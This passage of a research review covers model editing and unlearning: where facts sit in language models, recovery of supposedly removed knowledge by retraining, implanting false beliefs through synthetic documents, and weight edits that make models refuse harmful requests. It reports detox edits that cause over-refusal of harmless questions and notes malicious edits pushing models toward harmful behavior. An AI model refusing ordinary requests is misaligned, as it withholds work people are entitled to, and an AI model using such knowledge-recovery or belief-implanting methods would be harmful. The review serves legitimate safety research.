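Hase and colleagues judged edits mainly by the model's answer to a prompt. Removing knowledge is harder, because it should also stay hidden when someone rewords the question or trains the model further. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argued that location matters for removal if researchers find the components that look up the fact. They suspected that causal tracing favors the components that turn the fact into an answer instead. Changing only those would leave the fact available by other routes.

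They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict the athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer. The layers where accuracy rose quickly were the ones adding the information. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, and compared the results with those from editing traced components, random components and the whole model.

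All the edits used a sentence-completion prompt. When Guo and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions instead, the lookup edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any alternative. They also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining brought back up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

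The relearning result comes from only one task, because in the others the facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn whichever components the researchers had edited. The study also supports Hase's main finding: edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. But it adds that another way of locating knowledge can make a change more robust.

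Nobody knows where an ordinary model keeps a fact, so when an edit in the supposed location fails, it could mean either that the location was wrong or that location doesn't matter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these explanations by planting the knowledge themselves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on invented authors from a standard unlearning dataset, starting with the authors each model should keep. They then taught each model the authors it should later forget, changing only a random 10% of its value vectors, the rows of the feed-forward matrix that ROME and MEMIT also edit. Finally, they tried to remove those authors by changing either the same 10% or a different 10%.

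Knowing the true location made no clear difference. With one common unlearning method on Llama, a combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.619 in the true region and 0.625 in the random one. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, no difference was close to statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). In a separate comparison on ordinary fine-tuned models, random regions mostly did better than those chosen by three existing localization methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model can unlearn the same knowledge through changes in many places, but they did not test whether the knowledge would return after further training.

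Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) added that test in *LACUNA*. They planted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They split the people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They could then check whether an unlearning method had changed the weights that held the targeted details. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight shows more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance.

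The table shows results for email addresses in the smaller model. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without locating where they are stored. OracleGrad is a comparison method that is given the true location. The last column shows the share of tokens in each unwanted answer that the model still predicted correctly.

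| Method | Localization score | Answer tokens still correct |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% |

SimNPO removed most of the answers even though its changes were barely concentrated in the right weights, which agrees with Lee's finding that unlearning can work in many places. The relearning test gave more reason to care about location. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on details of other people, then asked up to 200 times for each forgotten email address. Many addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. But SimNPO resisted relearning as well as OracleGrad for phone and driver's license numbers, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex.

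OracleGrad's advantage may not come from location alone, because it also uses a different training objective from the other methods. Boglioni and colleagues did not test that objective on a random set of weights of the same size, a control that Lee's study includes. Combining Lee's control with the relearning test would show whether knowing the location makes removal last. Even a clear benefit might be hard to use in practice, because ordinary models may not keep a memory in any one place, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorizes to chosen weights during training.

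## What the findings imply for removing harmful knowledge and changing behavior

Developers might use weight edits to correct false facts, remove dangerous knowledge or change how a model behaves. The Berkeley papers test only factual edits, so applying their results to the other two uses is an inference. Other groups have tested those uses more directly.

### Correcting false facts

The Berkeley group's first study gave a reason for caution. When researchers edited a fact using a question, the model usually failed to state the new fact when it completed a sentence instead. Gupta and colleagues argue that such edits train the model to answer a question without changing its underlying knowledge.

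A real correction should also change whatever follows from the fact. A model edited to name a country's new president should give that person's birthplace when asked where the president was born. Cohen and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and proposed a way to test for them. Gupta and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that edited models use their new knowledge inconsistently.

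One possible reason is that the editing formula penalizes changes to the outputs for other keys. After the edit "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore", the model should also complete "Singapore is the capital of" with "Malaysia". But the subject of that sentence is Singapore, whose key is different from Malaysia's. If Singapore's key is among the preserved ones, the formula penalizes changing its output, even though the change would be correct.

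When a fact in a model is edited, it is often unclear what else should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compare editing to belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should respond to new information. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and no accepted rule determines how probable each option should become. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without the source or evidence people would use to judge what it means. It may also be unclear whose beliefs an edit changes, since a model can express the views of different characters in different contexts.

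Hase and colleagues also built an artificial setting in which the right response to a new fact is known. They generated sentences from a database of facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives exact probabilities for related claims after each new fact, and the edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from them.

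This problem is less serious for ordinary errors, because people usually know the true consequences and could edit those in too. But each correction would then require many edits, and repeated editing damages the model.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this approach. They wrote several paragraphs about a world in which a false fact was true, split them into single-sentence claims, and inserted the claims into Llama 3.3 70B with AlphaEdit. They compared this with a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 for each fact, and with training on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

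The researchers tested 24 false facts, including the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used this claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model to question its beliefs, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often establishing one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Models given the facts in a prompt applied them in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents usually passed both kinds of test, but the method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

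These results favor training on varied documents over weight edits when a model needs to reason with a correction. They don't show that document training can handle thousands of corrections, since the main experiments inserted one fact at a time. O'Neill and colleagues found that a smaller model lost general accuracy after training on only twenty facts, even with varied examples. Slocum and colleagues also didn't test ENCORE or StableEdit, although neither method was designed to make a model account for the consequences of an edited fact.

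### Removing harmful knowledge

Unlearning should remove the targeted knowledge from a model, but an edit can get full marks on the usual efficacy score even when the old answer is still the model's second most likely answer. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed.

ENCORE's early stopping may make this problem worse because it makes the new answer less probable. On Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that early stopping reduced the average probability of answers inserted with MEMIT from 0.77 to 0.41. Since probabilities add up to 1, the old answers could average at most 0.23 without early stopping. With it, they could average up to 0.41, even if each new answer remained more probable than the old one. The comparison doesn't include the old answers' actual probabilities, which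 may have been far below these limits in both cases.

This concern applies mainly to small numbers of edits. After thousands of edits, ENCORE's new answers outranked the old ones far more often than MEMIT's did, so a stable method should suppress more of the old answers. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge could instead continue each search until the old answer fell below a chosen probability. But longer searches caused the overfitting, so this could bring back some of the damage.

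Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, directly tested whether editing methods can remove knowledge, using them to replace correct answers with statements such as "I don't know". The table shows their results for 40 real-world facts in Llama-2-7B. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response. The unedited model scored 0.82. WISE, an editing method, stores its changes in a separate memory. Gradient difference and direct preference optimization are established methods of unlearning through training.

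| Method | Facts to forget (lower is better) | Facts to keep (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |

AlphaEdit gave the best balance, and its score on the forgotten facts rose only to 0.14 when the questions were reworded. It did worse on knowledge from recent fine-tuning, where the score for facts to keep fell from 1.0 to 0.25. ROME and MEMIT broke the model, but both scored almost as well as AlphaEdit when Li and colleagues combined five questions into each edit, with one shared refusal, which reduced 80 edits to 16. This fits the Berkeley finding that damage builds up with the number of edits, although combining questions also changes the content of each edit.

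It's less clear that the answers were gone. Li and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer, which was 0.35 both after AlphaEdit and after GRACE, an editing method that left most of the answers in the model's responses. AlphaEdit's refusals may therefore hide the knowledge without removing it. But the measure is hard to interpret, because a model that another method had wrecked scored higher, at 0.59. The LACUNA study gives clearer evidence, since many of the email addresses that AlphaEdit had suppressed came back after further training. Suppression may be enough for a model that people can use only through a company's service, but it offers less protection once anyone can retrain the weights.

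Another option is to prepare for removal during training. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a sample of other articles, the researchers switched those weights off so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

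The removal was much harder to reverse than ordinary unlearning. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, compared with 50 steps after RMU, a standard unlearning method. A model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects also needed 350. The method required about 5% more computation to reach the same performance on other topics. It also tolerated missing labels in a separate test with English and Spanish stories, where the researchers left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. After removal, the model knew no more Spanish than an ordinary model would learn from 2% of that unlabeled text.

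Shilov and colleagues used models that were tiny by current standards, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they had dangerous abilities. Developers must also choose what to isolate before training, so the method can't help with a danger they discover later. Users can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

The same training technique can make later unlearning less damaging, even if nobody deletes the reserved weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six models of the same size, using the technique for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The more they used it, the more the models' internal vectors for biology differed from those for other topics. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information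 about how it had been trained.

At the same level of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much performance on other topics as the best-separated models did under two of the unlearning methods. Under the third, it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and unlearning methods the same, which makes this stronger evidence than earlier comparisons. They acknowledge that the training technique may have changed other things besides the separation between topics.

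The result resembles the editing formula, in which an edit affects another input more when their keys overlap. Overlap could therefore help explain why thousands of edits disturb related facts. This is an inference, because Wybitul and colleagues compared whole topics using last-layer vectors, not the keys of individual facts.

### Changing behavior

None of the Berkeley papers tests refusal, honesty or goals. Their methods tie each edit to a particular subject and answer, but a disposition such as honesty usually has no single subject or fixed wording.

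Refusal is the easiest case, because many refusals begin with the same words. If adding one vector r to a layer's output makes the model refuse, the edit could take the form Δ = ruᵀ, where uᵀx is close to 1 for inputs x from harmful requests and close to 0 for all others. Such a direction u exists only if harmful requests share something at that layer that harmless ones lack. Honesty is harder to write this way because the honest answer depends on the question and on what the model knows, so no single r would produce it.

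In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make models refuse harmful requests. They left out ROME and MEMIT because both need an explicit subject. Their own method, DINM, finds the layer where the model's internal vectors differ most between a safe and an unsafe response to the same request. It then trains one matrix in that layer, the same kind that ROME edits, so that the model produces the safe response. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question, and DINM also adds a short instruction to every prompt.

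An edit using a single example affected responses to many other requests. On variations the edit had not used, including new questions and ways of getting around refusals, the share of safe responses rose from 44% to 87% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47% to 97% for Mistral-7B. In a slightly broader average, the added instruction produced about half of the improvement without any change to the weights. The edit without the instruction produced 85% of the improvement on Llama and 68% on Mistral, so the two effects overlap.

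DINM also worked less well when the layer to edit was chosen at random. Its average success rate fell from 97% to 68% on Mistral and from 89% to 80% on Llama. This is consistent with Hase's earlier finding about causal tracing, because DINM chooses layers differently and changes behavior rather than a fact. A random choice can also include layers where any edit would work badly.

The edits had side effects. Mistral's score on general knowledge questions fell from 51 to 48, partly because it began to refuse harmless ones, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. The edited models also tended to repeat themselves. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that DINM partly erases the source of harmful responses, but their measure of toxicity in the edited weights fell by only 2.7%.

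Later work found that the repetition could make the method look better than it was. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, tested DINM and a fine-tuning method on six models. Some "safe" responses were only a repeated word, which safety classifiers accept because it contains nothing harmful. Stronger edits tended to reduce unsafe responses but increase repetition. The edits also worked less well when they targeted several unsafe behaviors together. Dong and colleagues conclude that the approach is reliable only for certain models, a few behaviors at a time and some languages.

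This resembles the Berkeley group's finding that a ROME edit could succeed by its own measure while destroying the model's other abilities. In both cases, a narrow test missed the damage. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) describes a related problem, in which edited models refuse too much. Its proposed method, ToxEdit, checks the model's internal activity for signs of toxicity as it processes a request. ToxEdit preserved general abilities better than earlier editing methods.

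A behavior can also be written more literally as a fact, with a subject and an object. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a moral scenario the subject and the model's action the object, then use ROME and other methods to replace the action. They report that this changes the chosen behavior and can also shift the model's moral judgments in other scenarios, for better or worse. Because their formal goal is to leave responses to all other inputs unchanged, this wider shift is a side effect even when it is desirable. The shift suggests that edits can influence a model's general disposition, but it doesn't show that developers can control how far that influence spreads.

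The strongest argument for weight edits is that they are fast and easy to undo. ENCORE takes about 3.4 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B. A single ROME edit is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so a developer can store the two vectors and subtract their product later. Subtracting the latest edit restores the previous matrix, apart from rounding. Undoing an older edit is less exact, because the method calculated the later edits with the older one in place. A developer could therefore use a few edits as temporary corrections until the next round of training, which wouldn't require the model to keep working after thousands of edits.

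The ENCORE paper's impact statement describes a use of this kind, updating a model quickly after a natural disaster. Gupta and colleagues also warn about malicious edits and call for more research on governance. They don't explain how factual edits would lead to the "ethically aligned" models they hope for, and their experiments don't test whether they would. Huang and colleagues' results make the warning about malicious edits more concrete, since the same methods moved models both toward and away from harmful behavior.

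AI companies currently shape behavior through much broader training. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a written constitution. The January 2026 version, published in *Claude's new constitution*, explains why the models should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Document training succeeded in *Believe It or Not*, which gives some reason to expect that varied text can teach a model more deeply than isolated edits. But Slocum and colleagues tested beliefs about facts and left beliefs about values for future work.
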